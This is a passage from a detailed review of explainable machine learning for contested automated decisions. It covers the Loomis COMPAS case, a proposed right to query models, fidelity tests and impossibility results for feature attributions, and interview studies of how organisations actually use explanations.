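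But the gap is hard to interpret. One researcher coded every case. Recoding 50 of them two weeks later produced the same access rating for 47, which shows consistency but not that someone else would have agreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims were general. Challengers with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so this rule itself creates part of the gap. The regulatory actions in the sample were consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, most of which count as wins by definition.

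The sample also includes only disputes that reached a formal challenge. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and challengers may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing. Judges may grant access more readily when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges this selection and does not claim that access causes success. The figures are consistent with the view that challengers need evidence, but cannot show how many refused applicants would win with that evidence.

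The best-known case that Stewart classes as having no access is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The trial judge had relied partly on COMPAS scores that rated Loomis at high risk of reoffending, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The justices unanimously allowed the secret scores but limited how judges may use them. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the secrecy violated due process by preventing a defendant from challenging the score's accuracy and scientific validity. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

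Access might not have changed the result. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, points out in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the trial judge had independent reasons for the sentence, so the scores were not decisive. The justices also noted that Wisconsin had not tested the software on its own population, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. Loomis could not have filled that gap by examining his own score, because that would require comparing many defendants' scores with their later records.

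### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation" to give people evidence without a lawsuit. For 30 days after an adverse decision, a person could request access to a test version of the system and submit up to 50 altered inputs. For each one, the system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank. The organisation would have to run the tests on the same version of the model that made the decision. If a change that ought to be irrelevant reversed the outcome or moved the person's rank by more than 15 percentile points, the person could appeal, with no guarantee of success, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

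In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old engineer called Maria a score of 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. The score rises to 0.71 when she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and to 0.58 when she changes her name to Michael Gordon. The first result suggests that the software penalises age. But her application also mentions 25 years of experience, which someone who graduated in 2011 is unlikely to have, so the altered application is implausible. She scores 0.69 when she replaces older programming technologies with newer ones, but this changes the skills she claims to have. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should be irrelevant, and leaves the decision to an adjudicator.

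Queries would provide only some of the evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues call for. They would show what the model does with corrected data, but a person also has to know what is in her file. They would not show whether equally good models give different results for her, and they could not include evidence for which the model has no field.

One objection is that applicants could use queries to learn to game the system. Stewart replies that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical model, far too few to reconstruct it. This does not fully answer the objection, because an applicant needs to know only what would get her own application approved. If approval depends on her income being above some figure within a £64,000 range, she can find that figure to the nearest £1,000 in six queries by halving the range each time. The lender would then have to rely on checking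 the income she declares. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find it easier to adapt to such rules, so gaming could increase inequality.

Stewart also cites fair housing tests, used in the United States since 1968, in which testers submit paired applications that differ only in a protected characteristic. The feared gaming did not happen. But trained testers from civil rights organisations carry out these tests, not individual home-seekers, which suggests many people would need help to use a right to query. Organisations could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as in emissions-testing fraud. Stewart would counter this with unannounced audits, compulsory logs and penalties.

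Privacy limits the number of queries. With enough of them, someone could infer sensitive information from the answers, and Huang and Grote note that methods for preventing this work only if the number is small. But lowering the limit makes it less likely that a person with a valid complaint will find her evidence. Huang and Grote would let the balance between privacy and access to evidence depend on what is at stake.

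Companies may also object that queries expose trade secrets. Stewart's system would return scores without revealing the model's internals, and in areas such as fraud detection, only licensed representatives or other intermediaries would have access. Freiesleben and colleagues think EU law arguably already entitles people to the evidence they describe. They accept that providing it could be costly and could expose proprietary information, but reply that a right to contest decisions means little without such evidence. They add that if an organisation cannot support challenges to its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them.

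## Can an explanation's fidelity be measured?

Anyone who uses an explanation as evidence about a decision needs to know how well the explanation matches the model. Researchers have proposed many tests of this, but the results differ, partly because each test is based on its own assumption about what an explanation means.

### Agreement between surrogate and model

The most direct test is for explanations that make predictions of their own. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) describe a local explanation for a person $x$ as a region $R_x$ around her and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should match the black box $f$ there. Its local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the two differ:

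$$\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

To estimate the loss, a tester draws people from the region, runs both models on them and counts the disagreements. If the models disagree about 8 of 200 people, the loss is about 4%.

The loss means little unless the tester also reports the size of the region. A region that contains only the applicant gives a loss of zero, but the explanation then adds nothing to the decision she already has. If the region covers everyone, a low loss means the simple classifier could replace the black box. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that researchers have rarely measured how large these regions are.

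A surrogate can also match a model's decisions without matching its reasons. In the lending example, one linear surrogate reproduced all of Model A's decisions even though its slopes were Model B's. The test does not apply to SHAP, because a list of SHAP values specifies neither a region nor a classifier.

### Deleting features

For feature attributions, the usual test is to delete features and watch the model's score. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare three common versions:

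- Comprehensiveness deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest. A large fall in the score counts in the explanation's favour.
- Sufficiency keeps only those features and deletes the rest. Here a small fall is better.
- Infidelity makes many changes to the input, uses the attributions to predict how much each will move the score, and averages the squared errors. A low figure is better.

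In all three, the tester has to replace a deleted feature with another value, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. The altered application may also be unlike any in the training data, such as one with no income and a large mortgage. The score may then fall because the application is unusual rather than because income mattered to the original decision.

Deleting one feature at a time also misses joint effects, such as that of income and debt under Model A.

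### Retraining without the features

ROAR ("Remove and Retrain"), a test by Sara Hooker and colleagues, avoids the problem of strange inputs. The tester blanks out the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered data and compares its accuracy with the original model's. The blanks are not strange inputs for the new model because its training data contained them. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the method found features that carried important information.

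However, the result describes the retrained model rather than the original. Suppose income and rent carry the same information and the lender's model uses only income, so a correct explanation names income. When the tester removes income and retrains, the new model can use rent instead and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. ROAR also assesses a method across a whole dataset, so it does not show whether an individual applicant's explanation is accurate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use post-hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model, and so cannot retrain it.

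### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more modest check. A saliency map is an explanation highlighting the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. If the map describes what the network learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the false labels. This network does no better than chance on new images. If its map looks the same as a properly trained network's, the map gives no information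 about the relation between images and labels.

Plain gradients and the GradCAM method passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in an image without using a trained model.

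Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird, and the maps were similar when compared without the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that looking at a map is a poor way to judge it. Other metrics can mislead too. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some of the methods that failed had performed very well on earlier metrics.

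Later work showed that whether a method passes depends on how the test is set up. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that results may vary with how the tester randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. If an image contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector may both outline it, so similar maps before and after randomisation are weaker evidence of failure than they seem.

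Passing this check is also weak evidence that a method describes the model correctly. A program that used the model's weights to generate random numbers would pass easily, because its "explanation" would change whenever the weights did. The check can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot show that the methods that pass are accurate.

### Models built with known reasons

A tester can also build a model whose reasons are known and see whether the explanation recovers them. The multi-object images are an example, since the experimenters knew which object determined the label. As Krishna and colleagues note, the true reasons are not known for most real models, so the tester has to assume that a method that works on the artificial model will also work on the real one. Artificial models are often simpler, which probably makes the methods look better than they would on real models.

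Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle what the right attribution is, because attribution methods can answer different questions about the model. If an applicant has exactly the average income, a linear model's SHAP value for her income, measured against the average, is 0, while the gradient is the model's coefficient for income. Both values describe the model correctly, so which one is scored as wrong depends on whether the answer key lists coefficients or contributions relative to the average applicant.

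### When methods disagree

These problems matter more because the methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. For most of them, disagreement meant a difference in the top features, their order or their signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

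They then compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) on tables, news text and photographs. For a neural network trained on seven features of the defendants in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features, and stronger still on text. For the 11 top-ranked words, about a quarter of an average sentence, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time, compared with about 2% expected from random rankings.

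Their measure of shared top features is less useful for the COMPAS data because they compared the top five of seven features. Two random sets of five would share 71% of their features on average.

On photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. The rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both methods scored whole regions of an image. The correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) when they scored individual pixels.

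Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, and the second measures how much the feature contributed relative to a baseline. These can differ even for a linear model, so disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. But it does mislead a user who reads every list as "the features that mattered".

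Practitioners had no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 researchers and engineers. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the conflicts that included it, and gradient times input in 7% of those that included it. Some cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and others preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model relies on something absurd, because intuition favours the explanation that makes the model look sensible. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no solution, and two said they would use a metric such as fidelity. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, a total of 12 people.

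One response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This spares users the confusion of conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, as when SHAP and integrated gradients give identical results for Models A and B.

Another source of conflict is the choice among equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Suppose a lender can use income and rent almost interchangeably, and one accurate model relies on income while another relies on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other,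 so it changes if retraining replaces one model with the other. A stable ranking would be wrong about one of the models unless it was incomplete and left the two features unranked. The theorem does not rule out a correct ranking for the one model the lender uses.

### When the tests disagree

The two participants who would have turned to a fidelity metric would have had to choose one. Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same explanations in different orders. They construct a model with four features, all present, and a score of 20. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give these results:

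| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features lowers the model's score by 19, to 1, so it comes last on sufficiency. The third explanation is the worst at predicting the effects of single deletions, but deleting its top two features lowers the score the most. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

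Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to show, not that two of the tests are faulty. A list of two features could mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. The tester also has to choose which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight published tests from these three choices and argue that a tester should justify each choice by how people will use the explanation.

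Fidelity can be measured once an explanation's claim about the model is precise. A company that reports its explanations are "92% faithful" tells its customers very little unless it also names the claim and the test. If it can choose the test afterwards, it can probably find one that favours its explanations.

### What an attribution can reveal about a complex model

Choosing the right test does not help if the explanation lacks the information a user needs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who sees a feature's attribution and wants to know how the model would respond if that feature changed. An applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise her score, or a developer might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's diagnosis.

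Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

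Suppose the user wants to decide between two hypotheses, that the score rises with income and that it falls. Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. For any rule that she could use to interpret the attributions,

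$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and already reaches this limit, so no way of reading the attributions can guarantee better results than ignoring them.

For example, a model that uses only income might score an applicant earning £30,000 at 0.4 and the baseline, an income of £20,000, at 0.2. Completeness fixes the attribution for income at +0.2, the difference between the two scores. This doesn't show whether the score is rising, falling or flat around £30,000, because a flexible model could do any of these and still produce both scores. Conversely, changing only the score at £20,000 would change the attribution without affecting the model's behaviour near the applicant. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since income must receive the same attribution in a model that responds to income alone as it would if it were the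 only feature.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to be nonlinear within that neighbourhood. Moderately sized neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, so a user can answer the question from a linear model's attributions. The plain gradient also works for sufficiently small changes, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for those because they depend on the distant baseline.

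A guarantee that fails for the worst model might still hold for most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average case. They take the curves $ax^n-x$, draw $a$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compare the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ with the sign of the curve's slope there. They state that the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models whenever the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. This holds if the baseline also averages zero, but can fail otherwise. With $n=2$, the sign is wrong for about 31% of the curves when the baseline is split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, but for only 2% when it is always 0.8.

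Their experiments are better evidence about trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For a sample of inputs, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to tell if raising the feature increased the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but no method did well on images. Both questions concern small changes, which favours methods that examine the model near the input, but applicants and developers often ask them.

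Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead. To learn whether a watermark matters, a developer can vary its pixels many times and see whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, an important effect cannot be confined to a very narrow range of pixel values, so enough random trials will probably find it. In their example with 10 pixels, about 20,000 runs detect a relevant effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together.

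### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Günther and colleagues ask a more general question, which is whether an explanation tells its recipient anything about the model's behaviour that the prediction did not. Their definition starts from what she already knows. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all models that she considers possible. After seeing the prediction $f(x_0)$ for her own case, she can keep only the models that agree with it, and after seeing the explanation, only those that would also give that explanation:

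$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: g\text{ gives the same explanation at }x_0\}$$

The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other people, the models in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ can produce fewer patterns of predictions than those in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. It is uninformative if every pattern that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards.

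Informativeness differs from faithfulness, since an explanation that only repeats the model's score is perfectly faithful but uninformative. A gradient is informative to a recipient who knows that the model is linear, because the score and the gradient together determine the whole model. If she already knew the gradient too, she would learn nothing new from it.

Their main results, for numerical tables, show how much depends on this background knowledge:

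| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | limits on both slope and curvature |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | any differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on slope plus the counterfactual's score |
| SHAP (marginal version) | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
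| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |

Each proof for the middle column starts with an arbitrary pattern of predictions for the sampled people and constructs a model that produces both that pattern and the given explanation. For gradients, the construction takes a smooth function that makes the chosen predictions and reshapes it around the applicant, in an area too small to contain anyone in the sample, so that its gradient at her position matches the explanation. For a counterfactual, the model only has to pass through one more point, which a flexible function can always do.

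The applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's behaviour far from her, but only through its average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. If the features vary continuously, a random sample will contain no such person. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny compartment with any output, without changing anything that SHAP uses. An anchor might state that 95% of people who meet certain conditions get the same decision as the applicant. The tree can again give the sampled people any decisions, then adjust those for the rest of the group to keep the total at 95%. An anchor without exceptions is informative, because it fixes the decision for everyone who meets its conditions.

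Limits on complexity rule out these constructions. For gradients, a limit on curvature works because the slope can then change only gradually. A limit on slope alone is not enough, since the function could have the reported slope at the applicant's exact position and turn immediately afterwards. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 per £1,000 at the applicant's income, and the lender guarantees that this rate changes by at most 0.001 for each further £1,000. A raise of £5,000 must then add between 0.0375 and 0.0625 to her score. For a raise of £20,000, the increase could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

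If the lender reports a counterfactual's score, a limit on how fast the score can change is enough to guarantee that some nearby inputs would also be accepted. Suppose an applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have scored 0.55, that the threshold is 0.5 and that the score never changes by more than 0.01 per £1,000. She can then be sure that the lender would have accepted her on any income between £40,000 and £50,000.

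### How far the worst cases matter

These proofs consider all differentiable functions, but training tends to produce only some of them, and most of the models in the proofs would never arise in practice. The theorems of Günther and colleagues concern only certainty, so explanations could still usually be a good guide, as they were in the simulations by Wang and colleagues. The proof for SHAP also assumes continuous features. Loan data contain many features for which different people have exactly the same value, such as the number of dependants, and the construction does not work in the same way for these.

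A finite model may still not be simple enough. An ensemble that adds up 100 trees of depth six is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 600, which is far too high a limit to help. Even a moderate limit may guarantee very little. A tree of depth 20 has at most 1,048,576 leaves, so before the explanation it could give arbitrary outputs to 1,048,575 other people. A counterfactual uses up one more leaf and reduces this to 1,048,574. That makes the explanation informative, but no applicant could use the difference. Günther and colleagues therefore treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and do not claim that every informative explanation is useful.

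An engineer who knows that the model is a shallow tree can also draw conclusions from an explanation that an applicant who doesn't know this cannot. The results apply whether or not the lender is honest, and whether the explanation is calculated exactly or estimated. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations useful for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. The theorems are strongest as an argument against using an explanation alone as proof in an individual case.

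### What audits and reported limits could settle

An outside auditor might check explanations on behalf of the people who receive them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse an auditor, or a group of applicants pooling their letters, who sees only a random set of cases with their decisions and explanations. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside the region it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases required grows as the regions shrink, and regions often shrink exponentially as features are added. For example, if an explanation covers half the population on each of 20 independent features, its region contains about one person in a million. A thousand pooled letters would almost certainly include nobody else in that region, so the auditor could not tell an accurate explanation from an invented one.

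An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs can generate cases inside the region instead of waiting for them. If the explanation and the model agree on all of 300 random cases from the region, the auditor can be 95% confident that the local loss is below 1%, regardless of the number of features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that an explanation can pass this test and still mislead in some other way. Bordt and colleagues would add that such an auditor could examine the model without the explanation.

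Reported limits on slope, curvature or depth would help applicants who have no access to the model, but someone has to verify those limits. Running the model can disprove a claimed limit on slope by showing that two similar inputs get very different scores, but it cannot prove the limit, because the score may change steeply between the inputs tested. An auditor with the model's code can check the depth of a tree directly, but no limit on slope applies to trees, because their output changes in jumps. For neural networks, Günther and colleagues point to work by Mathieu Serrurier and others, who train networks whose slope cannot exceed 1. A lender that used such a network could state the limit in its refusal letters, although the limit may be too loose to tell an applicant much about the effect of a large change in her income.

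## Do explanations reach the people affected?

Even an accurate explanation cannot help a refused applicant who never sees it. The best-known evidence on who receives explanations comes from Bhatt and colleagues' interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. They conclude that organisations mostly use explanation tools to help engineers debug models, and that the people those models affect seldom get an explanation.

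### Two sets of interviews

Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led interviews with about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Most wanted help with their own work, such as learning why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether incoming data had drifted from the training data. Financial firms also had to audit every model internally before using it, and saw explanations as a way to check that a model was sound. Some interviewees had customers in mind. One company wanted to give people reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints.

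The other interviews covered about thirty people at some twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, academics and civil society groups together. Bhatt and colleagues asked these people which explanations their organisation had deployed, in what context and for whom. Feature attribution was the most common method, usually in the form of Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying global explanations. The study lists eight of the deployed uses:

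| Field | Task of the model | Explanation | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | loan repayment | feature attribution | loan officers |
| Insurance | risk assessment | feature attribution | risk analysts |
| Content moderation | malicious reviews | feature attribution | content moderators |
| Finance | cash distribution | feature attribution | engineers |
| Facial recognition | smile detection | feature attribution | engineers |
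| Content moderation | sentiment analysis | feature attribution | quality assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | access to Medicare | counterfactual | engineers |
| Content moderation | object detection | smallest change that fools the model | quality assurance engineers |

Engineers received five of these explanations and other staff received three. None went to a borrower, a policyholder or anyone else the model was used to assess. The eight uses are a selection, so this count is not an estimate of how often affected people get explanations. Some of the uses were also never meant to provide explanations to outsiders. In the last one, the team measured how much someone would have to alter a violent or pornographic image to get it past the filter, and telling uploaders this would help them evade it.

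### Credit, driving, Medicare and insurance

The credit case came closest to reaching the person affected. One organisation explains credit models for financial institutions. Before a model goes live, risk analysts review its Shapley values to check that it relies on the features a human would use. Loan officers, who can override the model, can also see the values. Customer support staff can use them to tell people what went into a decision, in messages such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Yet Bhatt and colleagues report that the institutions did not show these explanations to end users as the reasons for a decision, although the organisation hoped to do so eventually. Perhaps support staff could consult the values when a customer complained, but nobody sent them to customers routinely.

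The sample message would not have told an applicant much. The percentage is the size of one feature's Shapley value, ignoring its sign, as a share of the total for all features:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

Suppose age lowers an applicant's score by 0.11, debt lowers it by 0.04 and income raises it by 0.05. Ignoring their signs, these effects add up to 0.20, so the message gives age 55%. But the score is only 0.10 below the baseline, so age alone lowers it by more than the whole gap. If all three effects were a tenth as large, the message would still give age 55%, although the applicant's score would be almost the same as the baseline. The applicant also reads that age "positively correlated with the predicted outcome", but she has to guess whether that outcome is repayment or default.

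Another organisation analyses video of drivers' faces, but the drivers did not see the explanations its engineers used. The engineers used saliency maps, or heatmaps, to see why a smile detector reported smiles that were not there. The heatmaps also showed that a detector for raised cheeks was looking at the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. This worked for single videos, but the engineers could not combine the heatmaps from 100 million frames, since a given pixel shows different things in different frames. To detect drowsiness, they instead trained separate black boxes to recognise signs such as yawns and closed eyes, then fitted a simple model to the results to see which signs mattered.

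The organisation in the Medicare case wanted to help people applying to Medicare, a public health insurance programme in the United States, by flagging errors in their applications and using counterfactuals to show how to correct them. Its software used the training data to steer the search towards realistic changes and let experts rule out others. But the table lists engineers as the recipients of the explanations. The engineers could also use the average distance between applications and their counterfactuals to compare how robust different models were. This example is less independent than the others because two of the study's authors had helped to develop the method.

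In insurance, a company wanted to show drivers how it priced premiums for people like them. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. For a training example $z$ and a new driver $x$, the influence is

$$-\nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $L$ is the model's error, $\nabla_\theta$ gives its slope with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A model with a million parameters has a matrix with a trillion entries, and the company found the calculation too slow for customers. The results were also unsuitable. The most influential examples were often outliers, and the same ones came up for every driver. The formula suggests why. A model usually fits strange cases badly, which tends to make $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ large whichever driver $x$ is. A customer who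 asked about similar drivers would have learned about some very unusual ones. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential examples, but only one had deployed them.

### Why the explanations stayed inside

Bhatt and colleagues found several obstacles to showing explanations to outsiders, one of which was that organisations treated domain experts' judgement as the correct answer. When an explanation disagreed with the experts, the organisation doubted the explanation, and some had people check explanations before users saw them. The credit organisation preferred SHAP to LIME partly because LIME's results did not fit human intuition. Checks like these can also remove an accurate explanation of a model that behaves strangely, and an applicant may need that explanation to challenge a decision.

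Spurious correlations caused a related problem, because a faithful explanation includes them. An engineer can treat one as a fault to fix, as with the cheek detector, but a customer would be given it as the reason for a decision. Many organisations said they would be keen to use causal explanations if any were available.

Computing time also matters more when an explanation is for a customer, because a website has to respond while the customer waits, whereas an engineer can leave a calculation running overnight. A program that generates counterfactuals must also find changes that could happen in reality. Many existing tools made crude approximations or returned the closest training example with the opposite outcome, which in lending could be another customer's file.

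Three organisations raised privacy concerns, since outsiders can sometimes use explanations to reconstruct the model or learn about its training data. Many organisations had not decided what their explanations were for. Executives wanted them in order to honour the company's AI principles, and organisations sometimes treated explainability as a formality. Bhatt and colleagues advise organisations to identify who will receive an explanation, ask those people what they need, and find out whether they will only read it or also use it to change the model.

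These are the organisations' own accounts of why they did not explain more. Apart from privacy, the obstacles are technical or managerial, and nobody is reported as saying that a company might prefer customers not to have grounds for a dispute. Bordt and colleagues' argument about adversarial settings implies that companies would have this preference, but interviews with their staff are a poor way to detect it.

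### How far the study can be trusted

The sample was not random. Members of the Partnership on AI had joined a body concerned with responsible AI, so they may have been more interested than other companies in explaining their models, which makes their failure to reach affected people more striking. Fiddler Labs, however, had a commercial interest in the needs of data scientists, and one of its employees co-wrote the study. About half of the organisations that described their use of explanations were academic or non-profit.

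The choice of interviewees may also have favoured the main finding. Of the people who described deployed explanations, around a third were executives, half were scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. The study mentions no interviews with loan officers, complaints staff or customers. Engineers know most about engineering uses and may not know what a call centre tells people. Bhatt and colleagues write that explanations go "overwhelmingly" to engineers and data scientists, but they give no count of deployments to show how large the majority is.

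The claim that explanations rarely reach end users is also uncertain because Bhatt and colleagues use "end user" in two senses. They define it as the person who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, such as a loan officer, but elsewhere they use it for the people affected by the decision. Under their definition, three of the eight listed uses did reach end users, which makes the claim much weaker. It holds for all eight only if "end user" means the affected person.

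*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing people by what they know and what they need instead of by a single role. For example, the end users of a medical model could include doctors, patients and other medical staff. A doctor has to justify a recommendation, a patient has to decide whether to accept it, and a nurse needs to know how it affects treatment. The paper also cites Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that only developers use explanation methods, but the loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators in the table are counterexamples.

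The interviews date from about 2019, so they also say nothing about what organisations have done since.

### The workshop on external stakeholders

Members of the same team then held a day-long workshop with 33 people from five countries, including 15 machine learning developers, nine policymakers and six legal experts. Their report, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), states that explainable machine learning is not being used to provide transparency to outsiders. It cites the interview study for this claim, so this is not an independent finding. The workshop is more useful for the reasons participants gave for this lack of transparency.

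Some participants discussed the people who would have to produce explanations or pass them on. One, from a financial institution, said that data scientists did not ask for training in explanation methods because it did little for their careers. Doctors may have no time to learn how a diagnostic model fails, and participants suggested that hospitals might eventually employ specialists to explain this to them. A doctor could then pass an explanation on in conversation and give the statistics only to patients who asked. Software logs would not record an explanation given this way.

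Participants also worried about what would happen if explanations did reach the people affected. If a tool told people why a landlord had rejected them, brokers and experienced applicants would probably know how to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants might go on being rejected. In a medical example, a doctor tells a patient that his weight puts him at high risk. He loses weight but still has high blood pressure, which is not one of the model's inputs. The model now underestimates his risk because it had relied on weight as a sign of high blood pressure too. If many patients lost weight this way, the model would become less accurate. Participants thought privacy law made explanations based on other patients' records unlikely in healthcare.

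### Later studies

Three interview studies and a survey, published in 2025 and 2026, allow a partial check on whether the finding still holds.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked on language technology, five of them academics, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. Most said one reason they used explanations was to justify the model's output, often to win the trust of clients or users. But 11 of the 15 found their methods insufficient, and some said that an explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to clients. Slow calculations were still a problem, and large language models made it worse. The study did not record how many patients, job applicants or claimants received an explanation.

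In finance, explanations are also produced for regulators. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 professionals, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. A manager at an AI vendor said that explainability was "for the regulator mostly". A developer at one bank showed SHAP plots to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. The team could not understand the plots, so he sorted the patterns by hand into linear, inverse and complex ones. The vendor's manager described using language models to put Shapley values into plain words, while another interviewee said that people must keep checking the results.

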